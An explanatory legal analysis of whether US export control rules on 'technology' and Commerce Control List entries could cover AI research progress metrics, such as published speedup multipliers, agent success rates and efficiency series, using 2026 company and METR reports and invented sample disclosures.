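# Can US export controls on "technology" cover measurements of AI research progress?

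## AI progress metrics and how US export control works

Export controls are rules that require a government's permission before certain things leave the country. In the United States they apply to goods such as machine tools and computer chips, to software, and to "technology". In export control law, "technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. An engineer who emails the design of a controlled chip to a colleague abroad has therefore exported technology.

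AI companies now produce information that is hard to classify under these rules. They measure how much AI speeds up their own research, with results such as "twice as fast as before". These numbers are progress metrics, which describe how fast or how well AI research is going. They contain no know-how, meaning information that tells someone how to build or do something. A rival company or foreign government may still want them because they show how fast a competitor is moving and give some idea of how long a lead will last.

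If US export controls on "technology" cover such a figure, a company might need a license before it sends the figure to an office in London or shows it to a foreign employee in San Francisco. Otherwise, a government that wants to keep such figures from other countries will need a different legal tool.

### What companies published in 2026

OpenAI has released some of the most detailed figures. Many concern agents, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as writing and testing a program. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that in mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, at the prices outside customers pay. By then, agents across the research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, their total running time had been below the human total.

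On November 18, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report under the same main title. The median researcher's use was $2,400 a day, and agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model.

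Outsiders can measure some AI progress without the companies' help. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year. Anyone with access to the same models and enough money could run similar tests.

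METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5, concluding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate reached the general press the same day in an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

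The companies and METR published all of these figures voluntarily. OpenAI argues that companies should be legally required to track such progress publicly. It plans to keep publishing even without such a requirement, while weighing disclosure against the need to protect security and proprietary information.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show how one company strikes that balance. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions. Anthropic allowed the multiplier to be released but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details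 of bottlenecks and forecasts. The redactions were made under a private arrangement unrelated to export law, but they suggest what a company thinks its competitors could use.

### What outsiders can infer from a number

People can infer a lot from a single published figure, though with large uncertainty. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from the published fact that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output need not have risen eightfold. But if each line is as good and as concise as before, all the standard economic models Kwa tried imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the one about code quality.

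A series over time reveals more than a single figure because it shows the rate of change. The estimate in the title of Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* comes from trends fitted to the value of OpenAI researchers' agent use. The median that OpenAI published rose from $600 in its September report to $2,400 in its November report, which is two doublings.

METR's multiplier affected forecasts. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Within five days of METR's publication, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combined the twofold figure with METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This gave a speedup due to AI of about 1.7, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. All of the forecasters then predicted that an AI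 able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Previously, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A foreign intelligence service could do the same arithmetic and revise its view of the AI race, but it would learn nothing more about how to train a model.

Rounding can affect how much readers learn from a published figure. In a public report in August, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

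### Five sample disclosures

Some progress metrics are closer to know-how than others, so a legal test may treat them differently. Five sample disclosures, with invented numbers, cover the range.

| | Sample disclosure | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speedup multiplier | "AI makes our research 1.8 times as fast." |
| 2 | Success-rate table | Agents complete 60% of two-hour debugging tasks, 35% of two-hour design tasks and 15% of eight-hour design tasks. |
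| 3 | Spending per researcher | "Our median researcher uses $2,000 of AI a day." |
| 4 | Efficiency series | Reaching a fixed test score took 100 units of computing power in January, 79 in April, 63 in July and 50 in October. No methods named. |
| 5 | Attribution table | Of that twofold gain, a new mix of training data (proportions given) contributed a factor of 1.25, and a new learning-rate schedule (values given) a factor of 1.6. |

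The speedup multiplier summarizes a whole research organization in one number, and a reader cannot infer any particular practice from it. METR's estimate for Anthropic is its real-world counterpart.

OpenAI's reports contain data similar to the success-rate table. A rival could use such a table to decide where agents are worth trying, which makes it a little more practical than the multiplier. The success rates also depend heavily on how they are measured. For its September figures, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, so success did not always mean that the agent had worked alone.

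Spending per researcher measures an input to research and is a poor guide to output. A company can spend four times as much on agents and make much less than four times the progress. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of research would probably not keep up with its activity metrics, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become bottlenecks.

AI developers improve their models partly by using more computing power ("compute") and partly by finding better methods. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) puts both on one scale, effective compute, which compares two models by how much more compute the older methods would have needed to match the stronger one. The efficiency series measures only the part that comes from better methods. In the invented example, the compute needed for a fixed result halves in nine months, which helps the company as much as doubling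 its stock of chips. A rival whose own requirement fell by only a fifth over the same period would learn from this figure that there are better methods it has not found, but not what they are. Anthropic's redactions covered algorithmic progress estimates, the closest equivalent to this series in METR's assessment.

The attribution table contains know-how as well as progress metrics. For example, it gives the learning rate, which sets how strongly a model adjusts at each training step, and the schedule, which sets how that strength changes during training. A competent rival could copy these values into its own training code the same afternoon. The factors of 1.25 and 1.6 are still progress metrics, but listed beside the training recipe, they also show which parts of it are worth copying first.

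Companies hold this more detailed kind of material. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic gave it access to. The list includes metrics on pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training) and reinforcement learning (a later stage that rewards good results), the compute used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

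### The export control system

The Commerce Department's export controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, summarizes the act. ECRA lets the President control exports of items, including technologies, and restrict some high-risk activities of US persons. The President must use these powers mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian products and "dual-use" products, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Most weapons fall under separate State Department rules.

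Most controls in the EAR apply to an "item", which can only be a commodity, software or technology. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* describes a commodity as any article, material or supply except technology and software. A speedup multiplier is not an article, a material or a computer program, so if it is an item at all, it must be technology.

BIS lists the items it considers sensitive on the Commerce Control List. The list has ten categories, numbered from 0 (nuclear materials and miscellaneous) to 9 (propulsion and space vehicles). Each category has five groups: A for equipment and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), whose first two characters give the category and the group. The entry 3A090 covers certain advanced chips, because 3 stands for electronics and A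 for equipment and components. An entry for information about computers would begin with 4E. Policy on the list can change quickly. In January 2025, BIS added a control on the weights of the most advanced AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). Four months later, according to GAO, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the control.

Entries on the list, and the definitions behind them, often depend on measurable thresholds. For example, a NAND memory chip, the type that stores data in phones, counts as "advanced-node" once it has 128 layers. Performance figures therefore help determine which products the government controls, but this does not mean the government controls the figures themselves. A company that announces a 200-layer chip has not exported the chip or the knowledge of how to make one.

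Items that are subject to the EAR but have no entry of their own are classified as EAR99, which includes most ordinary consumer goods. Exporters can usually send EAR99 items abroad without a license, but an embargoed destination, a blacklisted recipient or a forbidden use, such as work on chemical weapons, can still create a license requirement. For example, BIS refers in its definitions to license applications for sending EAR99 farm products to Iran.

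A license is the government's permission for a particular export. Whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it, so the same chip may need a license for China but not for Canada. BIS can approve an application, approve it with conditions or deny it. Commerce also investigates violations, which GAO notes can be civil or criminal.

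### The order of the legal questions

A regulator who wanted to control one of the five sample disclosures would have to answer five questions. BIS instructs exporters to check whether information is published before they consult the control list, because published information is generally outside the EAR, but the order doesn't change the outcome.

1. Is the disclosure technology? The definition covers information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, among other things. BIS's examples of development technology include design methodology, engineering analysis and detailed process know-how. If the answer is no, controls that attach to items do not apply.
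2. Does an entry on the control list cover it? Technology with no entry is EAR99, and most exports of it need no license.
3. Has someone already published it? OpenAI's 46% is available to anyone with an internet connection. The harder cases involve figures that a company holds internally or shares with a few outsiders, such as the evidence METR saw and could not print.
4. Is there an export? Sending a file abroad is the obvious case, but showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States can count as well.
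5. Is there another route? BIS can write to a named company and impose a license requirement directly, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. ECRA also extends to some activities of US persons, so a control need not always begin with an item on the list.

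## Whether a progress metric is "technology"

*Part 772* of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's glossary for the regulations, defines technology as information "necessary for" the development, production or use of an item, or for its operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that ECRA's shorter definition includes information "in tangible or intangible form" that is necessary for developing, producing or using a commodity, software or other technology.

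BIS uses "necessary" in its definition of technology, so Mayer Brown's statement that the EAR use "required" instead is wrong for that definition. "Required" is a separate, narrower term that helps decide which technology falls under an entry on the control list.

A metric that doesn't meet the definition of "technology" is outside the EAR. BIS explained in its proposed rule *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2015) that technology is only a subset of information. In a note to *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, BIS now confirms that information that is not technology is not subject to the EAR, apart from the rules on foreign boycotts. Such information is not EAR99 either, because EAR99 is a category for items. BIS adds in the same part that it is describing how far it has used its legal authority, not how far that authority extends, so a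 metric outside the definition could still be within the power that Congress granted.

### Information, development and form

Almost anything a person can communicate is information, whether or not it is written down. For example, a speedup multiplier is information whether an engineer mentions it in conversation or records it in a spreadsheet.

"Development" is also broad. BIS applies it to everything "related to all stages prior to serial production", and its examples include design research, design analyses, design data, and the assembly and testing of prototypes. Much AI research fits these descriptions. A small trial run that compares two training methods resembles the testing of a prototype, and a study of why one method did better resembles a design analysis.

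"Serial production" fits AI less well, because a company reproduces a finished model by copying a file. BIS's rules on "specially designed" goods suggest how to separate development from production. Under those rules, work that only makes an existing product cheaper or more reliable is still production, while a new version with different basic performance is in development until it enters production itself. By the same logic, a company that trains a stronger successor to a model already on sale is doing development.

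BIS also lists the forms that technology can take, including tables, formulae and models. A success-rate table or an AI model is not technology merely because it takes one of these forms. The 2015 proposal included the list in the definition, but in the final version, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), BIS moved it to a note, explaining that the list illustrates technology and does not define it. Mayer Brown also points out that "models" has been in the text since at least 1996, long before anyone was exporting AI models of today's kind. Whether a table or model is technology depends on whether someone needs its contents to develop, produce or use an item.

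### The case for a broad reading

AI developers need test results to choose sensibly between designs. They train small models in several ways, compare the results and use most of their computing power on whatever worked best. If development includes design research and the testing of prototypes, then these results are information needed for development. A progress metric summarizes such results. The efficiency series fits this argument best, because each figure is the amount of computing power a company's current methods needed to reach a fixed score.

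"Necessary" can also mean less than "indispensable". In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court held that Congress's power to make "necessary and proper" laws extends to laws that are merely useful for carrying out its other powers. BIS has not defined the word for export purposes, but the 2016 rule implies that "necessary" covers more than "required" does. Four commenters had asked BIS to replace "necessary" with "required", to match the wording that the State Department was proposing for arms exports. BIS refused, explaining that "required" describes certain technology on the control list, whereas the EAR also apply to technology that is not on the list.

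The same rule also addresses design-to-specification work, in which a customer tells a manufacturer what a product must achieve and leaves the design to the manufacturer. A commenter asked BIS to exclude these specifications from the definition of technology. BIS declined because they can fall within the scope of development or production technology. A statement of what a product must do can therefore be technology even when it contains no instructions for building it. A rival that obtained the efficiency series could use it in a similar way. If it learned that other researchers had halved the computing power needed for a given result, it could set its own team the same target.

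BIS also said that whether the holder of a technology would readily share it with competitors is "a fairly reliable test" of whether the EAR apply. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment, it released the multiplier but withheld its estimates of algorithmic progress. This suggests that, under BIS's test, the multiplier would be outside the EAR and the estimates might be inside.

### What "necessary" leaves out

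On a narrow reading, information is necessary only if a developer could not do without it. A rival can build the same AI system without knowing how much another company's research has sped up. OpenAI, for example, had trained many generations of models before METR published its multiplier for Anthropic. A company that learned of a competitor's speedup might spend more or release a model sooner, but its engineers would still do the same kind of work.

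Taken literally, though, this reading excludes far too much. Developers can do without almost any single piece of know-how because an alternative usually exists. For example, they could replace the learning-rate schedule in the attribution table with another that works nearly as well. If "necessary" meant that no alternative existed, even the blueprint of a pump would not be technology, since other pumps exist.

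A more workable test is whether someone with all the other instructions could carry out the step without this information. Training code needs a learning rate, and an engineer who isn't given one must find it by experiment. The same code runs even if nobody knows the company's speedup multiplier.

Some experimental results meet this test. If researchers try ten learning rates and record the model's error with each, anyone who has to choose a rate needs either that record or the time and computing power to repeat the experiments. The record is useful because it connects each result to a particular design choice. A company that combines hundreds of such experiments into a single multiplier removes that connection, and nobody can work back from "1.8 times as fast" to the best learning rate. The broad reading is therefore right about raw results, but it does not follow that a summary of them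 is technology too.

The multiplier is probably not technology just because a company's managers may need it to plan their research. They also need the budget, the headcount and the electricity contract. If everything that guides a research program were technology, most of a company's management accounts would be too, and BIS's statement that technology is only a subset of information would mean very little. A foreign recipient has an even weaker claim to need the figure for its own development, since it describes someone else's organization.

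The other arguments for the broad reading are weaker than they look. *McCulloch* concerned a grant of power to Congress, whereas violations of the EAR can be crimes, and courts tend to resolve serious doubts about criminal rules in the defendant's favor. BIS's refusal to adopt "required" shows that "necessary" is wider, but not how much wider. The competitor test came up in a discussion of whether certain system descriptions had to be non-proprietary to escape control. It helps to sort information that is already technical, but it can't establish that information is technology, because companies also hide salaries and merger plans from their competitors.

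The specifications argument is harder to dismiss. A manufacturer needs a specification to know what to build, but a rival AI company already knows that it wants more capable models for less computing power. The rival would learn from the efficiency series how much improvement is possible, which is valuable, but it could pursue the same goal without that information.

A small change in the 2016 rule also favors the narrow reading. The proposal had included information "gleaned" through visual inspection, for example by a visitor to a factory. A commenter objected that this word made the value of the information depend on the viewer's ability, which nobody can know or measure. BIS agreed and changed the word to "revealed". Much of what outsiders learn from progress metrics similarly depends on their own ability. When the AI Futures Project used METR's multiplier to revise its forecasts, it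 supplied the model, the assumptions and most of the reasoning itself. The change applies only to visual inspection, but the same objection would arise if BIS classified a number by what a skilled analyst might infer from it.

### Development of what?

Information is "technology" only if it is necessary for an item, meaning a commodity, a program or a body of technical information. The speedup multiplier describes a research organization made up of people, computers and working habits, which is none of these. It is therefore hard to name an item that the multiplier helps anyone develop.

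The older definition made this even clearer by limiting the term to "specific information" necessary for a "product", wording preserved in the University of Washington's glossary entry *Technology*. The current version has neither "specific" nor "product". A regulator could argue that this change opened the definition to general information about broader activities, but BIS wrote in 2015 that its revisions were generally not meant to change the scope of the terms materially. It also noted that the existing and proposed definitions were both based on the one used by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods.

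The change from "product" to "item" does allow one argument that the multiplier is technology. Items include technology, so a company's written research methods could themselves be an item, and information necessary for developing those methods would also be technology. A regulator could then describe the multiplier as a measurement of the methods. But the multiplier still would not be necessary for developing them, because a researcher who wants to improve a method needs to know what the method is and where it fails, and cannot learn either from a company-wide average.

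The more natural object is the company's next AI model. Whether a model is software or technology then matters. BIS defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or that someone can convert into executable form. The code that runs an AI model clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the weights do, because they determine what the model does but are numbers the code uses in its calculations, not instructions. BIS placed them in a technology entry, 4E091, in its 2025 control. Mayer Brown notes that the control covered weights but left open whether whole models are technology.

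If a model is software, it is an item, and the information necessary to develop it is technology. The data proportions and learning-rate values in the attribution table would easily qualify.

To count as technology, the weights must themselves be necessary for developing, producing or using some other item. That item could be the software that runs the model, which is useless without the weights. It could also be something people build with the model's help, such as a chip, but that would require showing that they could not reasonably build it without the model. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not identify any item for which the company's models were necessary. Without such an item, the weights do not meet the definition, and there is no longer an obvious item for which the recipe for producing them is necessary.

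New versions of a model cause less difficulty. Under a second note to the definition, a modified design creates a new item, and technology for the modified design is technology for developing or producing that item. BIS gave the example of a company that makes a switch for civil aircraft and later changes it to work in a military aircraft. The information common to both switches keeps its civil classification, while the additional information needed for the military version falls under the stricter military entry. Similarly, an AI company that changes its learning-rate schedule creates technology for a new model. The note does not help classify the speedup multiplier, because the multiplier does not describe the design of any model.

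### Marketing information and system descriptions

The State Department's rules on arms exports, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), deal with summary information more directly. They control "technical data" rather than "technology". *§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), defines this as information required for activities such as the design, production, testing or repair of defense articles. The definition excludes "basic marketing information on function or purpose" and general system descriptions. A manufacturer therefore does not export technical data by saying in a brochure that its radar detects low-flying drones.

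The multiplier resembles the brochure because outsiders learn a result from it but not how to achieve that result. A similar exclusion in the EAR would probably exempt it. The exclusion would be less likely to exempt the efficiency series, because a confidential record of performance over nine months is neither basic nor marketing information.

The EAR contain no exclusion for marketing information, but the drafting history suggests that BIS did not leave one out in order to control such information. In 2015, BIS proposed to exclude information on the "basic function or purpose of an item", along with non-proprietary general system descriptions, and presented both exclusions as clarifications of its long-standing policy. In 2016, it dropped the first one because the phrase was too vague and because other provisions already dealt with the substance. BIS did not identify those provisions, which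 leaves exporters with some uncertainty.

BIS kept the exclusion for system descriptions but removed the word "general" as ambiguous and moved the exclusion from the definition to the rules on scope. It also kept the word "non-proprietary", although five commenters argued that certain proprietary descriptions should be free of control too, so a company could not rely on this exclusion for a secret progress metric. It would have trouble even with a public one, because BIS defines a system as a combination of equipment, parts, software and similar things that operate together, and a research organization does not fit that definition.

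The EAR have a license exception for "sales technology", meaning a standing permission to export it without the license it would otherwise need. eCFR's *§ 740.13 Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* also covers software updates and information on how to operate equipment. BIS would not need an exception for sales technology unless some of the information that sellers give buyers counted as technology, so commercial information is not automatically outside the definition. A bid to supply a machine tool, for example, may contain engineering detail.

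This does not make every sales figure technology, because the exception covers only information that already meets the definition. A speedup multiplier does not become technology by appearing in a sales presentation. The exception would also be of little use to a company that wanted to send a metric to its own research office in London, since the company would not be trying to sell anything.

### Test results and performance data

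BIS deals with test information most directly in its definition of "build-to-print technology", which is what a capable manufacturer needs to make a product from engineering drawings. The definition includes test and inspection criteria only if they are necessary to verify that the product is acceptable. For example, if a valve must survive an hour at 400 degrees, a factory needs that criterion to check its valves, but it does not need last year's 98% pass rate. The definition concerns production rather than development, but it shows BIS strictly applying the word "necessary" to test information.

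The ITAR's definition of technical data also includes information required for testing a defense article, which would naturally cover test procedures and equipment settings. It is more doubtful whether a test result is required for testing, because the result exists only after someone has run the test.

The exclusion for telemetry, meaning readings sent back from a distance, is more relevant. BIS adopted it when it changed the rules on satellites, and now lists telemetry, as defined in the space section of the control list, as information not subject to the EAR. The exclusion can support either side. BIS described it as a clarification, so it may have believed that readings of this kind were never technology. But BIS also thought that exporters needed to be told, and it limited the exclusion to telemetry instead of exempting measurements in general.

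A company that is still unsure can ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion. Neither will fully settle the matter, because under Part 734 exporters may not rely on such a response as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR. BIS can classify information under an entry without having decided whether it is an item at all.

### The five sample disclosures

On this element alone, only the attribution table is clearly technology.

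| | Sample disclosure | Item concerned | Is it technology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speedup multiplier | None | No |
| 2 | Success-rate table | The AI agents | No |
| 3 | Spending per researcher | None | No |
| 4 | Efficiency series | The company's models or training methods | Probably not |
| 5 | Attribution table | A particular model | Yes, at least the data proportions and learning-rate values |

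The success-rate table concerns an item if the agents are software. Information necessary for operating an item can be technology, so a manual for setting up the agents might qualify. But the table isn't necessary, since people can operate the agents without it and find out for themselves where the agents fail. Spending per researcher has even less connection with any item. It is accounting information about an organization, and a rival that matched the figure would spend more without learning how to build or operate anything.

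The efficiency series comes closest to being "technology". It comes from technical tests, it concerns the performance of models, and a rival could adopt it as a target. But it doesn't link any result to a design choice. If the company added that the fall from 79 units to 63 came from a particular change to the model's architecture, the figures would become part of a design analysis, and the narrow reading would no longer exclude them.

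The attribution table already contains links of this kind. Its data proportions and learning-rate values are know-how, so they are technology on either reading, provided that the model or its weights count as an item. A company might try to avoid this result by deleting the values and reporting only that a new data mix contributed a factor of 1.25 and a new schedule a factor of 1.6. That version is harder to classify. A rival could not copy the schedule from it, but would know to spend more research time on schedules than on data mixes, which could save months of experiments. BIS could reasonably call this the result of a design analysis. The company could reply that the rival still had to find the schedule itself, and the definition does not clearly settle who would be right.

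## The control list and the meaning of "required"

The attribution table clearly contains technology, but BIS could not normally require a license to send it to an office in London unless an entry on the Commerce Control List also covered it.

Each entry lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability. The exporter looks up these reasons in the Country Chart, a table of destinations, to see whether the export needs a license. Controls on some know-how about making the newest chips apply to every destination, while entries with only an "anti-terrorism" reason affect a handful of countries.

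### "Necessary" and "required"

The main limit on technology entries is the General Technology Note, the first part of BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 774—General Technology and Software Notes*. Under the Note, BIS controls technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of an item on the list. "Required" is narrower than "necessary", the word in the definition of technology. For example, a chipmaker needs to know how to filter the air in its plant. If it filters the air the same way for slow chips and fast ones, that know-how is necessary for making the fast chips but not "required".

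Mayer Brown confused the two words, which is easy to do given how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drafted its rules. In a note to its definition of "required", BIS states that technology outside the State Department's arms list is subject to the EAR if it is "required" for a commodity or software that is subject to the EAR. The note is meant to divide technology between the two agencies, but read alone it seems to make "required" the test for whether the EAR apply at all. In BIS's example, a minor component covered by the EAR goes into a military aircraft on the arms list, and the know-how for making the component stays under the EAR.

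Someone who mistook "required" for the definition of "technology" might send unlisted know-how to a blacklisted company, believing that no restriction applied.

BIS defines "required" technology as only the portion that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". In its example, a product is on the control list if it operates at 400 megahertz (MHz) or more. With production technologies A, B and C, a manufacturer can make the product run at no more than 399 MHz. When the manufacturer adds D and E, the product reaches 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required", even though the manufacturer also uses A, B and C to make the controlled product.

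"Peculiarly" does not mean "exclusively", and BIS notes that different products may share the same required technology. Under the General Technology Note, this technology stays controlled even when someone applies it to a less strictly controlled product, so the manufacturer can't remove the controls on technology D by using it in a slower model.

BIS explains "peculiarly responsible" further in its definition of "specially designed", a term that applies to goods and software. One entry covers devices specially designed to set off explosives electrically. BIS does not count a garage door opener, even though someone could use its coded signal to trigger a charge, because its range is short and its encoding is simple. BIS would count a device with a longer range, protection against interference and signals specific to blasting caps, because it has a "direct and proximate causal relationship"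 to the controlled function. This explanation applies to "required" technology only by analogy, but both definitions use the phrase "peculiarly responsible".

Some entries set no numerical threshold. For example, BIS lists certain aircraft because they are "for military use", so any technology peculiar to making military aircraft is "required", however minor. A control on AI could likewise specify a function instead of a test score.

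### A parallel example for AI

Suppose the control list covered any AI model scoring 80 or more on a standard test, and a company has 50 units of computing power for a training run. With its January methods, the company would need 100 units to reach a score of 80, as in the efficiency series. If each doubling of computing power adds 6 points, a 50-unit run with those methods would score 74.

By October, the company has found the two improvements in the attribution table. The new data mix makes each unit of computing power 1.25 times as effective, and the new learning-rate schedule makes it 1.6 times as effective. Together they make the run's 50 units as effective as 100. The expected score is 80 + 6 × log₂(E/100), where E is the computing power that the January methods would have needed for the same result.

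| Methods used in a 50-unit run | E | Score | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January methods | 50 | 74 | No |
| January methods and new data mix | 62.5 | 76 | No |
| January methods and new schedule | 80 | 78 | No |
| January methods and both improvements | 100 | 80 | Yes |

The January methods correspond to A, B and C, and the data mix and the schedule correspond to D and E. The company crosses the threshold only when it uses both improvements, so the data proportions and learning-rate values in the attribution table could be "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled score.

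The efficiency series records only that the company could cross the threshold with 50 units by October. Suppose a rival has 50 units and the January methods. If it read the series and started a training run the same day, its model would still score 74, but if it read the attribution table instead, its model could score 80.

Unlike technologies A, B and C in BIS's example, which cannot reach 400 MHz, the January methods can reach a score of 80 if the company doubles its computing power. The company could therefore argue that the data mix and the schedule only reduce the computing power needed for a controlled model, and that no method is peculiarly responsible for a score that anyone with enough chips can reach. BIS could reply that this company had only 50 units, and that the two improvements took its model over the threshold.

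The definition does not settle this dispute, but the company's argument could backfire. A, B and C are not controlled because they cannot get past 399 MHz. If the January methods can produce a controlled model, they have no such limit, and BIS might claim that parts of them are "required" too.

### Knowing that a gain is possible

A regulator might object that the efficiency series is more useful than this comparison suggests. A rival that knows a twofold gain is possible can avoid giving up too early, and may waste less time on ideas that promise only small gains.

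Suppose a rival has ten ideas to test, exactly one of which produces the gain, and has no clue which one it is. If it tests them in random order, it needs 5.5 tests on average to find the right one, whether or not it has seen the series. But seeing the series gives it a reason to continue. A rival that doubts the gain exists might stop after three tests, with only a 30% chance of having found it.

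The series is therefore valuable, but this does not make it "required", because BIS's test concerns what is responsible for the controlled item's performance. The series might lead a manager to fund more experiments, and those might reveal a method that improves the model. That connection is much less direct than the "direct and proximate" relationship that BIS described for explosives. The objection is also too broad, because it would mean that a chipmaker exports "required" technology when it tells a foreign customer in confidence how fast its next chip will be.

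The objection is stronger for a version of the attribution table without the values. If a rival learns that a new schedule produced most of the gain, and only four of its ten ideas involve schedules, the average number of tests needed to find the right one falls from 5.5 to 2.5. This information shortens the search as well as encouraging the rival to continue. Even so, the schedule is what raises the score, and the rival still has to find it. The savings are a good reason to consider a new entry on the control list, but a weak basis for interpreting an existing one more broadly.

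### The entries nearest to AI research

To classify technology, an exporter picks the likely categories, checks the entries for military and space items, and then works through the remaining entries in the technology group. The entries closest to AI research are in Categories 3 (electronics) and 4 (computers). The table below uses the August 2026 text of *Part 774—The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR.

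| Entry | Main subject of the technology |
|---|---|
| 3E001 | Developing or producing many listed chips, chipmaking machines and materials |
| 3E002 | Developing or producing certain processor cores |
| 3E905 | Developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors, an advanced design |
| 3E993 | Certain chipmaking equipment and improvements to it |
| 4E001 | Listed computers and related software, and the development of "intrusion software" |
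| 4E906 | Certain components and software for quantum computers |
| 4E992 | Less strictly controlled computers and certain software |
| 4E993 | Equipment for processing several data streams |

None of these entries covers know-how for training AI models in general. The August text also contained 4E091, the 2025 control on model weights, but Gayed (2026) reported in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that BIS has since repealed the rule that created it.

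AI companies do have other information that the list covers. For example, if a company designs its own advanced chips, the designs may fall under 3E001. The same entry covers technology for the chips in 3A090, which AI developers use to train models. But a learning-rate schedule is not technology for developing or producing a chip, even if the company uses it on thousands of chips.

Two of the chip entries resemble the sample disclosures. BIS specifies that 3E905 includes "process recipes", meaning the conditions and parameters for a particular manufacturing step. Learning-rate values and data proportions are the same kind of information for a step in training a model, but BIS has no equivalent entry for models.

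The other is 3E993, which includes technology designed or modified to make certain lithography machines process over 1% more wafers per hour. (Lithography machines print circuit patterns on the wafers that manufacturers cut into chips.) The threshold is a rate of improvement, much like a progress metric, but the entry covers the technology that produces the improvement. A report that throughput rose by 3% is not designed to increase throughput, so it would not qualify.

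The computer entry, 4E001, covers technology for the "use" of many listed computers as well as for their development and production, and a company that trains a model is operating a computer. BIS excludes "use" technology for the computers in 4A090, an entry for machines that contain advanced AI chips. But some computers that meet the same performance limits fall under an older entry, 4A003, and "use" technology for those can still be covered.

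Even for those machines, a training recipe would probably fail the test. BIS defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and it has advised exporters that information must cover all six activities unless an entry names some of them separately. A learning-rate schedule covers at most one. It also isn't responsible for the computer's controlled performance, because it doesn't change how many calculations the machine can perform per second.

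Training know-how could still fall under 4E001 if the model were listed software. One entry, 4D004, covers software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", a category of hacking tools. Another, 4D090, covers software specially designed or modified for developing or producing the computers in 4A090. If a company trained a model specifically for one of these purposes, and if the model counted as software, 4E001 would cover the know-how required to develop it. A general-purpose model that is good at hacking or computer design is a harder case, because the company did not design it specially for either task.

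A few other entries sound more relevant than they are. The "neural computers" in 4A004 are hardware that imitates neurons, not ordinary computers running neural networks. The phrase "the automatic generation of source codes" in 4D993 sounds like a coding agent, but that part of the entry covers only software that generates code from data collected by certain listed sensors.

In January 2020, BIS placed a temporary control on certain software for training neural networks to recognize objects, such as vehicles and houses, in satellite-style images. The control covered only software with a graphical interface and several other specific features. In the table listing the control, the corresponding row for technology was empty, so the control did not extend to the know-how behind the software. The software was due to become EAR99 on January 6, 2023, unless BIS reclassified it or renewed the control,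 and the table shows no later renewal.

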